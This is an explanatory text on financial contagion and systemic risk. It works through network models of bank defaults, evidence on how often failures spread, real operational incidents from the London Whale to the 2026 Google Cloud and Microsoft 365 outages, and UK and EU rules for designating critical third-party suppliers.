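Suppose that each failing firm owes money to ten others, and that each of those has a 5 per cent chance of failing as a result. Then *R* is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 and the expected total is 2 failures. If thinner buffers raise the chance to 9 per cent, *R* becomes 0.9 and the expected total is 10. A rise of four percentage points in each creditor's risk has increased the expected number of failures fivefold, which somebody looking at only one creditor would not see.

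Even at *R* = 0.9, about 39 per cent of initial failures in this example cause no others, since 0.91¹⁰ is 0.39. The average of 10 comes from many short episodes and a few very long ones, so a run of contained failures is weak evidence of how close *R* is to 1. Once *R* reaches 1, the formula no longer applies, and a cascade can continue until too few firms remain to sustain it.

*R* can change during a crisis. Bush and colleagues point out that firms may amplify shocks more when they have already used up their capacity to absorb them. *R* can also measure pounds of loss instead of firms. Suppose that several banks hold the same bonds, and that each pound of loss forces them to sell bonds, which lowers the price and costs them another 60p. The total loss is then 1 / (1 − 0.6) = £2.50 for each pound of the original shock. This can happen even if the banks owe each other nothing. Glasserman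 and Young describe a fuller model of this kind, in which capital rules force banks to raise more cash the further the price falls.

They derive a limit of the same form for losses that travel through debts. Here β is the largest share of its debts that any bank owes to other financial firms. At each step, at least 1 − β of the shortfall falls on depositors and others outside the network. Each pound of loss beyond a failing bank's own capital can therefore cause at most 1 / (1 − β) pounds of missed payments. Among 90 large European banks, they estimated shares from 0.02 to 0.43, with a median of 0.12. The largest share gives a limit of about £1.75.

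That figure is reassuringly low, but it leaves out default costs. If these doubled every shortfall, so that a bank with 90 to meet debts of 100 paid only 80, the limit would rise to about £14. The limit is not a forecast, but it suggests that default costs matter at least as much as the number of links.

### When links absorb a shock and when they spread it

It is tempting to conclude that fewer links are always safer. The two best-known theoretical results say otherwise, at least for some shocks.

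*Financial Contagion* (Allen and Gale, 2000) models an economy with four regions, A to D, whose depositors sometimes need their money early. Normally two regions have many early withdrawals and two have few. Banks therefore hold deposits with banks in other regions and draw on them when their own customers want cash. This insurance works because total demand for cash stays the same.

Allen and Gale then add an event to which the banks had given no probability. Region A has slightly more early withdrawals than usual, and no region has fewer. Deposits between regions can move cash around but cannot create any. Every bank tries to withdraw from the others, the withdrawals cancel out, and region A has to liquidate long-term investments at a loss. What happens next depends on the pattern of deposits:

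- *In a ring*, A's banks hold deposits only in B, B's in C, C's in D and D's in A. If the withdrawals are more than A can absorb, and D's loss on its deposits in A is more than D can absorb, all four regions go bankrupt. The loss grows on the way, because each bankrupt region has to liquidate its own investments.
- *In a complete network*, each region holds smaller deposits in all three of the others. The same shock can stop at A, because B, C and D each take a loss small enough to absorb.
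- *In separate pairs*, A and B hold deposits in each other, as do C and D. The crisis may spread from A to B but cannot reach C or D.

The complete network contains the crisis even though each region holds 50% more in other regions' deposits than it does in the ring. The size of each link matters more here than the total. However, the banks in the model thought the shock was impossible, so they could not prepare for it. Real banks might have kept more cash if they had seen it coming.

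Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, found that the complete network loses its advantage when the shock is large enough. They compare networks in which every bank owes the same total to other banks, so only the pattern of debts differs. Each bank also has outside creditors, such as depositors, who are paid first. If *n* banks each normally earn *a* and owe *v* to these creditors, the system's spare cash is *n*(*a* − *v*). Provided that debts between banks are large enough to carry losses, this amount separates small shocks from large ones.

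Suppose ten banks each earn 105, owe 100 to outside creditors and owe another 100 to other banks. Each has 5 to spare, or 50 in total, so the dividing line is 50.

If one bank's earnings fall by 40, its spare cash covers 5, which leaves a loss of 35. In the complete network, nine creditors share this loss and take about 3.9 each, so none of them defaults. In the ring, one bank takes all 35, absorbs 5 and passes 30 to the next bank, and so on. Seven of the ten banks default before the system has absorbed the loss.

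If the fall is instead 60, the remaining loss is 55, but the other nine banks can absorb only 45 between them. In the complete network, they are all creditors of the bank hit by the fall, so all ten banks default. All ten also default in the ring. If the banks were split into two separate groups of five, only the five in the affected bank's group would default.

Splitting the banks into two separate groups leaves the total loss at 60. In the complete network, the ten banks' owners lose 50 and the stricken bank's outside creditors, such as depositors, lose 10. With two groups, the owners of five banks lose 25 and those creditors lose 35. Acemoglu and colleagues still rank the separated network as more stable because, in the main version of their model, each default also destroys a long-term project.

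The dividing line also falls when several banks get into trouble at once. With *p* banks hit, it becomes *n*(*a* − *v*)/*p*, so in this example two simultaneous shocks of more than 25 each would cross it. A common cause that moderately weakens many banks can therefore turn a network that normally absorbs losses into one that spreads them.

Gai and Kapadia (2008) had reached a similar view by a different method in *Contagion in Financial Networks*, which has the same title as the later survey. They call financial systems robust yet fragile because contagion may be very unlikely but could have extremely widespread effects when it happens. They also warn that a system's past resilience to large shocks is a poor guide to the future. The ten-bank example shows one reason why, since a network that had survived every shock up to 49 without a second default could lose all ten banks to a shock of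 51.

### How much domino defaults explain

These theorems show what can happen in a network, but not how often it does. Most of the evidence suggests that defaults rarely pass from bank to bank, and that other processes cause more of the damage.

Researchers usually study this by taking data on loans between banks, simulating the failure of one bank and calculating which others would follow. Upper (2011), in *Simulation methods to assess the danger of contagion in interbank markets*, reviewed these simulations and concluded that contagious defaults are unlikely, though in some countries they could bring down a substantial part of the banking system. When the actual loans are unknown, researchers can generate many possible networks that match each bank's total interbank lending and borrowing. *Assessing interbank contagion using simulated networks* reports negligible effects in the vast majority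 of these networks and a substantial loss of solvency in a small percentage.

*Risk Assessment for Banking Systems* offers the most direct comparison, combining data on all Austrian banks with a model of their loans to each other. Similarities between the banks' portfolios were a larger source of systemic risk than contagion. These *common exposures* are much like the shared supplier, since one event hurts many banks directly. Contagion was rare in the model but could still wipe out a major part of the banking system.

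Glasserman and Young explain why one bank's failure should rarely cause others to fail. In one of their examples, bank A has assets of 100 and capital of 5, and its creditor, bank B, also has capital of 5. A fails if it loses 5, but has to lose 10 before B fails as well. If A has a 1 per cent chance of failing, then for a broad family of loss distributions the chance that it also causes B to fail is at most 0.01 per cent. A third bank, C, has capital of 1 and bears only a third of B's shortfall, so A has to lose 13 before C fails too. The chance of that is at most about 6 in a million. A real bank in B's position would usually be more likely to fail because of its own bad loans than because of A's failure.

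They also compare the expected losses of a whole network with those of the same banks without any links between them. Suppose the banks are alike, each has a 1 per cent chance of failing from its own losses, and β is 0.43, the highest share in the European data. If default is costless, the links add at most 1.8 per cent to expected losses. The result holds for many kinds of shock, including those that hit several banks together.

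This is a strong argument against treating domino defaults as the main danger, but a weaker argument that links do not matter. Expected losses average good and bad years together, whereas regulators of systemic risk worry about the bad ones. The limit also rises with the banks' own chance of failing, to about 18 per cent if that chance is 10 per cent, as it might be in a crisis. It leaves out default costs and the reactions of creditors who expect trouble.

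Those omitted processes may be the important ones. Young and Glasserman (2014), in *How likely is contagion in financial networks?*, highlighted bankruptcy costs and losses from falling confidence. If investors begin to doubt a bank, the market value of its debt drops before it misses a payment. Its creditors' assets are then worth less, which gives investors a reason to doubt the creditors too. Their later survey describes this as one of the most important ways networks amplify systemic risk in practice. Creditors may also stop lending, and banks that lose funding may withdraw their loans to others as a precaution.

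Contagion, common exposure and amplification need to be distinguished. Common exposure alone can cause many institutions to fail, as it did in the 1980s, when hundreds of American savings and loan institutions failed although they had few debts to each other.

In many crises the three work together, and it can be impossible to tell how much of the loss each one caused. In the earlier chain, with buffers of 40 and no default costs, B survives with 20 to spare if A's loans lose 30. If B instead loses 25 on its own loans, it survives with 15 to spare. But if a fall in property prices causes both losses, B has only 15 + 80 = 95 to meet a debt of 100, and defaults. The common exposure has used up so much of B's buffer that the rest cannot stop the contagion.

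Bank of England staff use the word "propagate" to cover both transmission and amplification, which avoids separating them. Bush and colleagues also accept that a single model of all the relevant firms, markets and effects on the economy is well beyond current data and methods. They propose to combine models of different parts of the system with judgement and information from firms.

### Three questions to ask about a loss

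For telling a spreading loss from one that is merely large, the models suggest three questions.

**Does the outcome depend on links between the parts?** One can test this by asking what would happen without the links if each firm's own risks stayed the same, as Glasserman and Young do for banks. The links may be indirect, such as a shared supplier. If each of the hundred firms had its own supplier instead, the expected number of failures would still be one, but a year with more than ten would be practically impossible.

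The total harm can exceed the sum of the direct losses. In the chain with thin buffers and default costs, a direct loss of 30 becomes 72. With the shared supplier, the harm exceeds the direct losses if a hundred simultaneous failures cost more than a hundred separate ones would, as they do when customers have nowhere else to go.

**Would protecting each part separately fail to prevent it?** Bank C deals only with B, so a supervisor checking C might never look at A's loans, two steps away. Buffers of 40 did contain the loss, so protection at each firm can work, but whoever sets the buffers needs to know about the whole chain. With forced sales, separate protection can make matters worse, as Crockett warned.

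| Example | Depends on links? | More than the direct losses? | Does separate protection fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bank loses £10 billion and its customers move elsewhere | No | No | No |
| A hundred firms stop with their shared supplier | Yes, through the supplier | Yes, if customers cannot switch | Yes, unless each firm has a replacement ready |
| A chain with thin buffers and default costs | Yes | Yes, 72 against 30 | Yes, unless the buffers allow for the whole chain |
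| Forced sales of the same bonds | Yes, through the price | Yes | Yes, because each sale hurts other holders |
| Every bank loses 6 per cent on its own loans | No | No | No |

The last row shows a problem with using the questions as a definition. Suppose that a hundred banks each have capital of 5 for every 100 of loans, and owe each other nothing. A severe recession then costs each of them 6. They all fail without contagion, and capital of 7 would have saved them. Yet losing all its banks would threaten a country's financial system, and neither the UK nor the EU definition requires the failures to spread. The losses would probably also grow beyond 6, because households and businesses would lose access to credit and payments, and the second answer would then change. The questions show how a harm comes about and which remedies could work, but three negative answers do not prove that the system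 is safe.

They also don't show how bad the harm is. A failure that costs one firm's owners and creditors 500 does more damage than the chain that loses 72, even if nobody else is affected. Spreading a loss can also be the better outcome, as it is for the ten banks facing a shock of 40, nine of which survive because they share it. A regulator with limited time might well put a large contained risk ahead of a small systemic one. But more capital at that one firm could deal with the contained risk, whereas a hundred firms that share a software supplier could all double their capital and still have no software on the day the supplier failed.

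## Which real failures spread and which stayed contained

Nobody can rerun a real incident without the links between firms, so one can only trace what failed, whom it hit and what stopped the damage. The FPC published its method for doing this in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2024). The method covers *operational incidents*, such as computer failures, cyber-attacks and botched procedures, rather than bad loans or falling prices.

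### How an incident becomes a threat to stability

In the FPC's framework, an incident can start inside a firm, at one of its suppliers, or outside the financial system, as with a power cut or a pandemic. How much harm it does depends first on the firm's own vulnerabilities. These include weak processes, poorly trained staff, the risks of moving to new technology, and reliance on data that must be accurate and available on time. Only the firm can fix these, and its microprudential supervisor oversees that work.

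The FPC then lists four vulnerabilities of the system as a whole:

- *Interconnectedness and opacity.* Firms rely on each other, and on each other's suppliers, in ways that are hard to see in advance. Adeney, Hitchins and colleagues (2024), in *Operational resilience in a macroprudential framework*, a paper by Bank of England staff, give the example of a bank that disconnects from a payment system it believes hackers have entered. The bank protects its own data, but may stop payments that others were counting on.
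- *Concentration.* Many firms use one of a few providers and cannot switch quickly.
- *Correlation.* Firms that use the same software or follow the same practices can fail in the same way at the same time. They may also have planned to use the same fallback, which cannot serve them all at once.
- *Dependence on data.* If traders cannot get prices, or banks doubt that their records are correct, they may stop dealing with each other.

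An incident then spreads through three channels. *Operational contagion* occurs when one firm's outage stops others from working. *Financial contagion* occurs when the outage costs others money or leaves them short of cash. *Loss of confidence* occurs when customers and trading partners pull back, perhaps from healthy firms that they think have the same weakness. An incident threatens financial stability if it disrupts vital services, which the Bank groups as making payments, channelling savings into lending and investment, and insuring against risk.

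The FPC considers a loss of confidence the channel most likely to cause instability, because firms can often process payments by hand or borrow elsewhere but cannot easily restore trust. This view is plausible, but it rests more on reasoning and the history of bank runs than on operational incidents, none of which has yet clearly caused instability this way in Britain.

The framework's central claim is that the system's vulnerabilities create risks beyond the sum of individual firms' risks. Liz Oakes, a member of the FPC, made the same point in a 2026 speech, saying that such features can make a shock's impact on the system "greater than the sum of their initial firm-level impacts". For example, adding up the risks of the hundred firms with one software supplier would not reveal that they all fail together.

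### Losses that stayed where they fell

In 2012 a trader nicknamed the London Whale lost JPMorgan £4.4 billion through what the Bank of England describes as unauthorised trading. The loss stayed contained because JPMorgan's capital was large by comparison. The bank's owners bore the loss, and JPMorgan kept paying what it owed to everyone else. A loss big enough to threaten its solvency could have spread to the many other firms that deal with it.

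TSB, a British retail bank, moved its customers' records to a new computer platform in 2018. The records arrived intact, but the platform began to fail immediately, affecting every branch and a significant proportion of TSB's 5.2 million customers. Regulators later fined the bank £48.65 million for failures in managing the project's risks, including those of outsourcing. For customers who could not get into their accounts, this was far more serious than the London Whale's losses. But other banks kept working, and TSB could have prevented the failure on its own by managing the project better.

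A 2012 outage at RBS, NatWest and Ulster Bank, which belonged to the same group, came closer to spreading than TSB's. It directly affected at least 6.5 million customers, not many more than at TSB. But according to Adeney and colleagues, it also stopped the three banks from taking a full part in settlement, the process by which banks pay each other.

### When the trouble moved

The stress in liability-driven investment funds in September 2022 is the only episode here in which the UK financial system became unstable. It began with a financial shock, a sharp fall in the price of gilts, which are UK government bonds. Many of the funds had bought gilts with borrowed money, so when prices fell they needed more cash or collateral from the pension schemes that had invested in them.

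Suppose a fund owns £300 million of gilts, bought with £100 million from pension schemes and £200 million of debt, so its assets are three times its own money. If gilt prices fall by 10 per cent, its assets fall to £270 million and its own money to £70 million, which raises the ratio to almost four. The schemes could bring the ratio back to three by sending £20 million to repay debt. If their money does not arrive in time, the fund has to sell £60 million of gilts, which lowers the price for every other fund.

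In 2022 pension schemes' money often arrived late, which amplified the crisis but did not start it. The Bank of England found that the schemes' decision-making procedures had delayed some transfers, and that some custody banks, which look after the funds' assets, could not keep up with the number and complexity of the requests. Custody banks with automated systems managed relatively well. Pooled funds had particular trouble because each had many small investors. The Bank of England eventually stopped the forced selling by buying gilts.

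The effects of a cyber-attack in the United States spread the other way, from an operational fault to other banks' finances. The Bank of England summarises a 2022 study by Kotidis and Schreft, who used confidential data to trace the effects of the attack on a technology supplier. Several of the supplier's client banks had trouble sending payments over Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments, so banks that did not use the supplier received less money than usual.

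Such a shortfall matters because banks use the day's incoming payments to fund their outgoing ones. A bank that starts the day with 20 in reserves, expects to receive 90 and must pay 100 should finish with 10. If only half the expected money arrives, it has 20 + 45 = 65 and is 35 short. It must then borrow the 35 or pay late, and paying late passes the shortage to the next bank. In the American case, the banks drew on their reserves and borrowed from each other or from the Federal Reserve, and the shortage went no further. Their own precautions were a large part of why it stopped, but they also needed somebody able to lend.

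Two ransomware attacks, in which criminals typically lock a company's data and demand payment to release it, tested how easily firms could replace a supplier. The first, in January 2023, hit ION, whose software helps firms process derivatives trades. Few companies offer that service, and the attack disrupted clients' processing of trades and cut off data they needed. A year later, a similar attack on EquiLend, a securities trading platform, left its clients struggling to manage their own risks and send required reports to regulators.

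The other attack of 2023 hit the American broker-dealer ICBC Financial Services in November. It was an important clearer of US government debt trades for the high-speed trading firms that supply much of that market's liquidity. The FPC had correctly warned in 2019 that a few firms did most of this clearing. The attack caused some disruption, but the wider effect was limited because the market as a whole offered traders several other ways to deal.

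### Shared technology, 2023 to 2026

In July 2024 the cyber-security company CrowdStrike distributed a flawed update to its software for Windows computers. According to Adeney and colleagues, it affected around 8.5 million devices worldwide, including some at UK high street banks. Each firm was affected because it had installed the same product, not because the fault spread from another firm. Bank of England staff judged that the outage did not threaten financial stability because a fix came quickly.

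Quick recovery also protected UK payments when central systems failed. The Bank of England's settlement system handles more than £700 billion on an average day. On 14 August 2023 a technical fault stopped it for six hours, and on 18 July 2024 an outage at Swift, the international messaging service, stopped settlement in the UK's high-value payment system for four hours. On both days every payment still went through by the evening, as the FPC requires for critical payments. Time acts as a buffer, much as capital does in a chain of unpaid debts, because a payment due today can wait several hours with little harm. After that, the harm may grow quickly.

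#### Google Cloud, 20 October 2026

Google's London region has three zones in separate buildings, so that one can fail without the others. Heaton (2026), in *Which suppliers could you not work without for a day?*, summarises Google's preliminary account of how one zone failed. Its building lost mains power at 06:53. Batteries took over, but neither the main control system nor its backup started the diesel generators. The batteries ran out at 07:00 and every server in the zone went off. Google said the incident lasted 6 hours and 10 minutes, while ITPro's *The Google Cloud outage explained*, published before Google's account, gave roughly eight hours.

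During the Google Cloud outage, customers of the online bank Revolut could not pay by card, withdraw cash or transfer money for several hours. Some customers of HSBC and Lloyds Banking Group had trouble logging in, and remote court hearings in England and Wales lost their video system. The Indian Express' *Google Cloud outage triggers service disruptions across UK banks and websites* (2026) cautioned on the day that a link to the outage had not been confirmed in every case.

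The other two zones limited the damage, at least for customers whose systems could run in them. A firm could therefore have partly protected itself by paying for capacity in a second zone and checking that its systems could switch to it. Checking its suppliers would have been harder. Scott Dawson of the payments company DECTA asked, in comments to ITPro, how many banks know whether their backup supplier uses the same Google infrastructure as their main one.

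#### Microsoft 365, 12 and 13 November 2026

The Microsoft outage lasted longer and spread much further, because the failure cascaded inside Microsoft's own network. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* sets out the sequence:

1. In July, Microsoft began installing a fix that contained a hidden defect in its gateway servers, which pass users' requests to services such as email. It caused no trouble for more than three months.
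2. On 11 November an unrelated problem took nearly 14 per cent of the gateway's capacity out of service.
3. Early the next day, Microsoft's Teams service switched from another gateway to this one. Such switches are a routine way of keeping services running, but this one added to the load.
4. At the American peak about 15 hours later, the defect began to freeze servers. Microsoft's systems sent their traffic to the remaining servers, which then froze too. Within two hours more than 80 per cent had stopped responding.
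5. The barriers that should have kept the fault within one part of the network also failed.

The extra load in step 4 depends on how many servers are left. If a hundred servers normally share the work equally and 14 are out of service, each of the other 86 has about 1.16 times its usual load. If only 20 are left, each has five times its usual load. Sharing the work therefore protects the servers against a small failure but spreads a large one, as happened with losses in the complete network of ten banks. The same effect slowed recovery, because the first servers to return received all the waiting traffic and froze again.

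Microsoft had tested the fix, but ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that the tests used weaker machines with fewer processor cores, where the defect was less likely to appear. Active disruption lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports problems in more than 70 countries and at hundreds of NHS hospitals, GP practices and community services, some of which cancelled operations or went back to paper records.

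Teams chats and meetings worked for most of the outage, so many people had another way to communicate. The delayed emails eventually arrived, and Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) says that none were lost. Microsoft now plans to divide the gateway into smaller zones, which addresses contagion between servers but does not change how many organisations use the same email service.

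The consultancy Anderson Economic Group estimated losses from the outage at about $7 billion. The figure is rough, since people catch up on some delayed work later, but it is broadly comparable with the London Whale's £4.4 billion. The London Whale loss fell on the owners of a single bank, while the outage affected organisations around the world. Even so, an outage can be systemic for a health service but only a nuisance for banks. Section 9C covers only the UK financial system, which a cancelled hospital operation does not threaten.

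### Applying the three questions

The table applies the questions drawn from the models to these incidents.

| Incident | Depends on links? | More than the direct losses? | Does separate protection fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| London Whale, 2012 | No | No | No |
| TSB, 2018 | No | Little sign of it | No |
| Pension funds, 2022 | Yes, through gilt prices | Yes | Yes, because each fund's sales hurt the others |
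| US payments attack | Yes, through missing payments | Yes, but reserves and loans contained it | Partly, since some banks needed to borrow |
| ION, 2023 | Yes, through a shared supplier | Some knock-on disruption | Yes, for clients with no replacement |
| ICBC, 2023 | Yes, through clearing | Little | No, if clients have another route |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Yes, through shared software | Unclear | Partly, since firms can test or delay updates |
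| Google Cloud, 2026 | Yes, through a shared data centre | Unclear | Partly, since firms can use a second zone |
| Microsoft 365, 2026 | Yes, among servers and among users | Probably | Yes, unless users have another service ready |

The second column is the easiest to fill in. The third is the hardest because it requires comparing the harm when many firms stop together with the harm if the same firms had stopped on different days, and nobody has measured this for the recent outages. When only Revolut's cards fail, a customer can use another bank's card. If several banks' cards fail on the same morning, some customers will have no working card, but the published accounts do not give how many.

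Only the pension fund episode has a clear yes in all three columns, and it is also the only one that began with a fall in prices. For the technology failures, the strongest evidence of systemic risk is that many firms stopped at the same time. There is less evidence that the harm then grew.

### What the European count adds

These cases are famous because they were unusual. The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) provides a broader sample. It counts every major technology incident that EU financial firms reported for 2025 and closed with a final report. There were 3,383, an average of 0.18 per firm covered by the rules.

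| Share of the major incidents | |
|---|---|
| Involved a system failure | 51% |
| Had effects in more than one country | 31% (1,056 incidents) |
| Originated in a failure by a third party | 29% |
| Affected other financial firms as counterparties | Under 18% |
| Involved a cyber-attack or other security breach | 10% |
| Affected more than ten countries | About 8% |
| Affected more than a million transactions | About 1% (30 incidents) |

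Most of these incidents were small, and almost 60 per cent affected fewer than a thousand clients. Few reached other firms, even though the system is so connected. The authorities suggest this may be because firms caught problems early and their safeguards worked.

The 18 per cent figure is less useful for judging common dependencies because it covers harm to the reporting firm's counterparties, which makes it closest to a measure of contagion. If one supplier's failure stopped a hundred banks, each bank could truthfully report no harm to its counterparties beyond what the supplier had already done to them. The 29 per cent figure is a better guide, but it includes suppliers that serve only one firm, and other financial firms as well as technology companies.

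Each firm hit by an event also files its own report, so a single failure at a large supplier can appear in the total dozens of times. You therefore can't tell from the total whether a hundred reports reflect unrelated faults or one shared fault. Differences in reporting between countries and sectors make comparisons harder still.

Two events in 2025 were large enough to show as peaks in the monthly figures. On 27 February a storage fault stopped the euro area's main system for large payments, T2, for about ten hours and the area's securities settlement system for about eight. Some salaries and pensions arrived late. The operators recovered by switching to a second site and checking that the data were sound.

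On 28 April the electricity grid failed in Spain and Portugal for about ten hours. Backup generators kept the data centres of the major banks and insurers running throughout, but customers without internet access could not reach them. Many branches had no power, and many people could not pay for their shopping because card terminals had lost their connections or run out of battery.

### How much a quiet record proves

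In March 2024 the Bank of England wrote that no operational incident in the UK financial sector had yet caused financial instability. That still appears to be true. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, after the Google and Microsoft outages, judged that the UK financial system had been resilient and that spillovers between markets had been limited. The same day, the Bank said of the two outages that financial firms must not depend too heavily on one supplier, according to Eastmoney's *英国央行：近期微软和谷歌的服务中断凸显了金融机构不能过度依赖单一供应商的重要性* (2026).

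The 2024 statement is the FPC's own judgement, and it covers only instability that an operational incident causes. It therefore leaves out 2022, when operational delays made an existing crisis worse.

Going years without a rare event is weak evidence about how likely that event is. Suppose a country has gone twenty years without an operational failure destabilising its financial system. If the true chance of such a failure is 1 in 1,000 each year, the probability of twenty years without one is 98 per cent. If the chance is 1 in 50, the probability is still 67 per cent. Although the second risk is twenty times the first, twenty years without a failure are only about one and a half times as likely under the first.

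Near misses mostly show how failures spread. The ICBC attack showed that traders could find other routes, and the American payments attack showed that other banks could cover a shortage of cash. Neither shows what would happen if the other routes were also down or every bank was already short of cash. A system can have many contained failures and still have a few very long ones, as in the model of cascading failures.

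Lucky timing can make a system look safer than it is. The settlement fault of August 2023 ended at lunchtime, which left the afternoon to clear the backlog. If the six-hour fault had begun at noon, there would have been little or no time left to finish the day's payments. An attacker can choose the time, which is one reason Adeney and colleagues treat cyber-attacks as different from accidents. Past records also can't include new kinds of fault. The hardware malfunction that stopped T2 had never been seen in similar systems anywhere in the world.

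The frequency of past failures is likely to understate the present risk, though nobody can say by how much, because the conditions behind those failures are changing. Oakes cited figures from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre showing more than 200 nationally significant cyber incidents in 2025, up from 89 in 2024. The Paypers' *FCA, BoE, and PRA issue cyber resilience guidance* (2026) reports that financial firms notified the Financial Conduct Authority of 38 cyber incidents in October 2026, the second-highest monthly total in five years. The November *Financial Stability Report* linked more capable AI to a growing cyber threat and to greater dependence on common technologies and providers.

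Better reporting will fill only some of the gaps. New UK rules on incident reporting take effect in March 2027, but firms will not have to report near misses, as Mondaq's *Operational Resilience* explains. The European count leaves out about 15 per cent of the major incidents notified in 2025, because no final report had arrived by the cut-off date. Some of those may have been among the hardest to resolve.

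Regulators partly make up for the limited record of real failures by rehearsing hypothetical ones. The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* describes a test, launched in April 2026, of how firms would cope with the failure of a cloud provider. The Bank plans to publish the findings in summer 2027. Firms take part voluntarily and work through the scenario on paper. The exercise can reveal, before any outage, that firms rely on the same fallback or that a service has no substitute, but it can't show whether customers would stay calm.

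## How regulators designate suppliers on which many firms depend

For a long time, financial regulators could supervise a bank but not the companies that ran its software. They could question the bank about its cloud provider, but they couldn't tell from one bank's contract how many other banks would also stop if the provider failed. UK and EU law now let the authorities designate such suppliers and oversee them directly. The UK calls such a supplier a *critical third party*, and the EU calls it a *critical ICT third-party service provider* (ICT is information and communication technology).

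Contracts do not solve the problem because each one covers only two parties. Cloud contracts usually follow a *shared responsibility model*, which divides the security work between the provider and the customer. *PS16/24* (2024), a joint policy statement on the UK rules from the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA, points out that this model ignores the combined effect when one provider's failure disrupts many firms that may also depend on each other. Some suppliers' replies to the regulators' consultation suggested that they did not understand how an outage in their services could threaten financial stability.

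Problems at third parties were the leading cause of the operational incidents that firms reported to the FCA between 2022 and 2023, although one respondent argued that there was no evidence suppliers needed to be more resilient. The reports show that such failures are common, but not that any of them was systemic.

### The UK test

The FPC had been monitoring firms' reliance on shared suppliers since 2017, according to HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024). In 2021 it concluded that this reliance could increase risks to financial stability unless regulators oversaw the suppliers directly. In 2023 Parliament added a chapter on critical third parties to the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*.

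Under section 312L, the Treasury may designate a supplier only if it believes that a failure or disruption of the supplier's services to financial firms "could threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system". The Treasury must consider two factors:

- *Materiality*, meaning how much the services matter to activities that are essential to the UK economy, or to the stability of the financial system or confidence in it.
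- *The number and type of financial firms* that the supplier serves.

Like the Basel Committee's score for banks, the test is based on how much damage a failure would do, not on how likely it is. A very reliable supplier can therefore qualify. The failure also does not have to spread from one financial firm to another.

Section 312L covers confidence as well as stability, so it is broader than the definition of systemic risk in section 9C of the Bank of England Act, which mentions only stability. One respondent to the consultation wanted the regulators to leave confidence out of their rules because it was too subjective. The regulators kept it because it is in the statute and because the FPC considers loss of confidence the most likely way for an operational incident to cause instability.

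The regulators usually recommend suppliers to the Treasury, which makes its own assessment. The Bank of England's *The Regulators’ approach to the oversight of critical third parties* (2024) explains how they choose. They consider how many firms use a supplier and whether those firms are systemically important. They also consider whether a disruption could create, amplify or spread risks, and how fast. A service is not systemic just because one bank could not do without it.

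The regulators also consider some factors that the Act does not mention. One is how easily firms could replace the supplier, including whether rivals have enough spare capacity and how long a move would take. Another is whether the supplier has direct access to firms' assets, such as their data, which a hacker could reach through the supplier. The regulators do not usually recommend designating a supplier if a UK authority already supervises the resilience of the same service, or if the supplier serves only firms in its own group.

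The Treasury expects each case to take about six months. It normally gives the supplier three months to respond and takes up to three more to decide. It then makes the designation by regulations, which neither House of Parliament debates or approves. It can also remove a designation, usually on the regulators' advice.

### What a designated supplier has to do

The Treasury designates a legal entity, but almost all the rules apply only to its *systemic third party services*, those whose failure could threaten the financial system. The main exception is the duty to be open and co-operative with the regulators, which covers every service that the supplier provides to financial firms. When the Treasury designated BlackRock's American management company, Reuters' *Le Royaume-Uni désigne la plateforme Aladdin de BlackRock et Bloomberg* identified the service concerned as Aladdin, a platform that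 other institutions use to manage investments. BlackRock's own funds are a separate business.

For its systemic services, a supplier must:

- meet eight requirements on resilience, including ones on cyber-security, changes to its systems, its own supply chain and how it would end a service;
- assess its own compliance within three months of designation, and every year after that;
- test whether it could keep each service going in severe but plausible scenarios, and rehearse its response to an incident with a sample of its clients;
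- report serious incidents to the regulators and affected clients as soon as practicable, with a final report normally due within 30 working days of the incident's end.

The supplier must also set a maximum tolerable level of disruption for each systemic service. The regulators originally expected this limit to be compatible, where possible, with the limits that client firms set for themselves, but dropped this expectation after consultation. A supplier could therefore in principle set a limit of eight hours even if some of its clients can tolerate only four hours of disruption.

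The regulators can demand information, appoint experts to review a supplier, and order it to take or stop an action. A supplier that follows an order meant to protect the financial system does not have to pay damages for doing so, unless it acts in bad faith or breaches human rights law. For instance, if it were ordered to disconnect one customer to protect the others, that customer could not claim compensation from it.

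This part of the Act does not let the regulators fine suppliers, but they can publicly criticise a supplier that breaks the rules, restrict its services, or ban it from serving financial firms. They may impose a restriction or ban only if it will not threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. This condition is harder to meet when a supplier is hard to replace, so a complete ban is least likely for the suppliers that matter most. For those suppliers, the power to give orders is probably more useful.

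### Article 31 of DORA

The EU's regime is part of the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which began to apply in January 2025. Article 31 has the three European Supervisory Authorities designate critical providers together, using four criteria:

- *Systemic impact.* They consider how a large failure at the provider would affect the stability, continuity or quality of financial services, taking into account how many financial firms use it and the total value of those firms' assets.
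- *The importance of its clients.* They count the systemically important institutions among the clients, and consider how far other financial firms depend on those institutions.
- *Reliance for critical or important functions.* They look at how far firms depend on the provider for these functions, whether they buy from it directly or through a subcontractor.
- *Substitutability.* They ask whether real alternatives exist, and how difficult it would be to move data and work to another provider.

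DORA requires every financial firm it covers to keep a register of its ICT contracts. According to MFSA's *The European Supervisory Authorities Designate Critical ICT Third-Party Providers* (2025), the authorities first collected data from these registers and then assessed how critical the providers were. A provider has six weeks to object before the authorities make a final decision.

Each critical provider has a *lead overseer*, which is whichever of the three authorities is responsible for the firms that hold the largest share of assets among the provider's clients. A provider that mainly serves banks will therefore normally come under the European Banking Authority. The lead overseer can request information, investigate and inspect the provider, and recommend changes, for example to security or the use of subcontractors.

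The provider has 60 days to accept a recommendation or explain why it will not. If it withholds information or obstructs an inspection, the lead overseer can charge it up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for at most six months. The maximum total is about 0.5 per cent of its annual turnover. A provider that co-operates but rejects the recommendation does not face these charges, but national supervisors can, as a last resort, make financial firms suspend or end their use of its service.

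### Who is on the lists

The European authorities published their list on 18 November 2025. It named 19 companies, according to Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025). The total was the same in July 2026, when the law firm Linklaters compared the UK and EU regimes in *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*. DORA requires the authorities to update the list every year.

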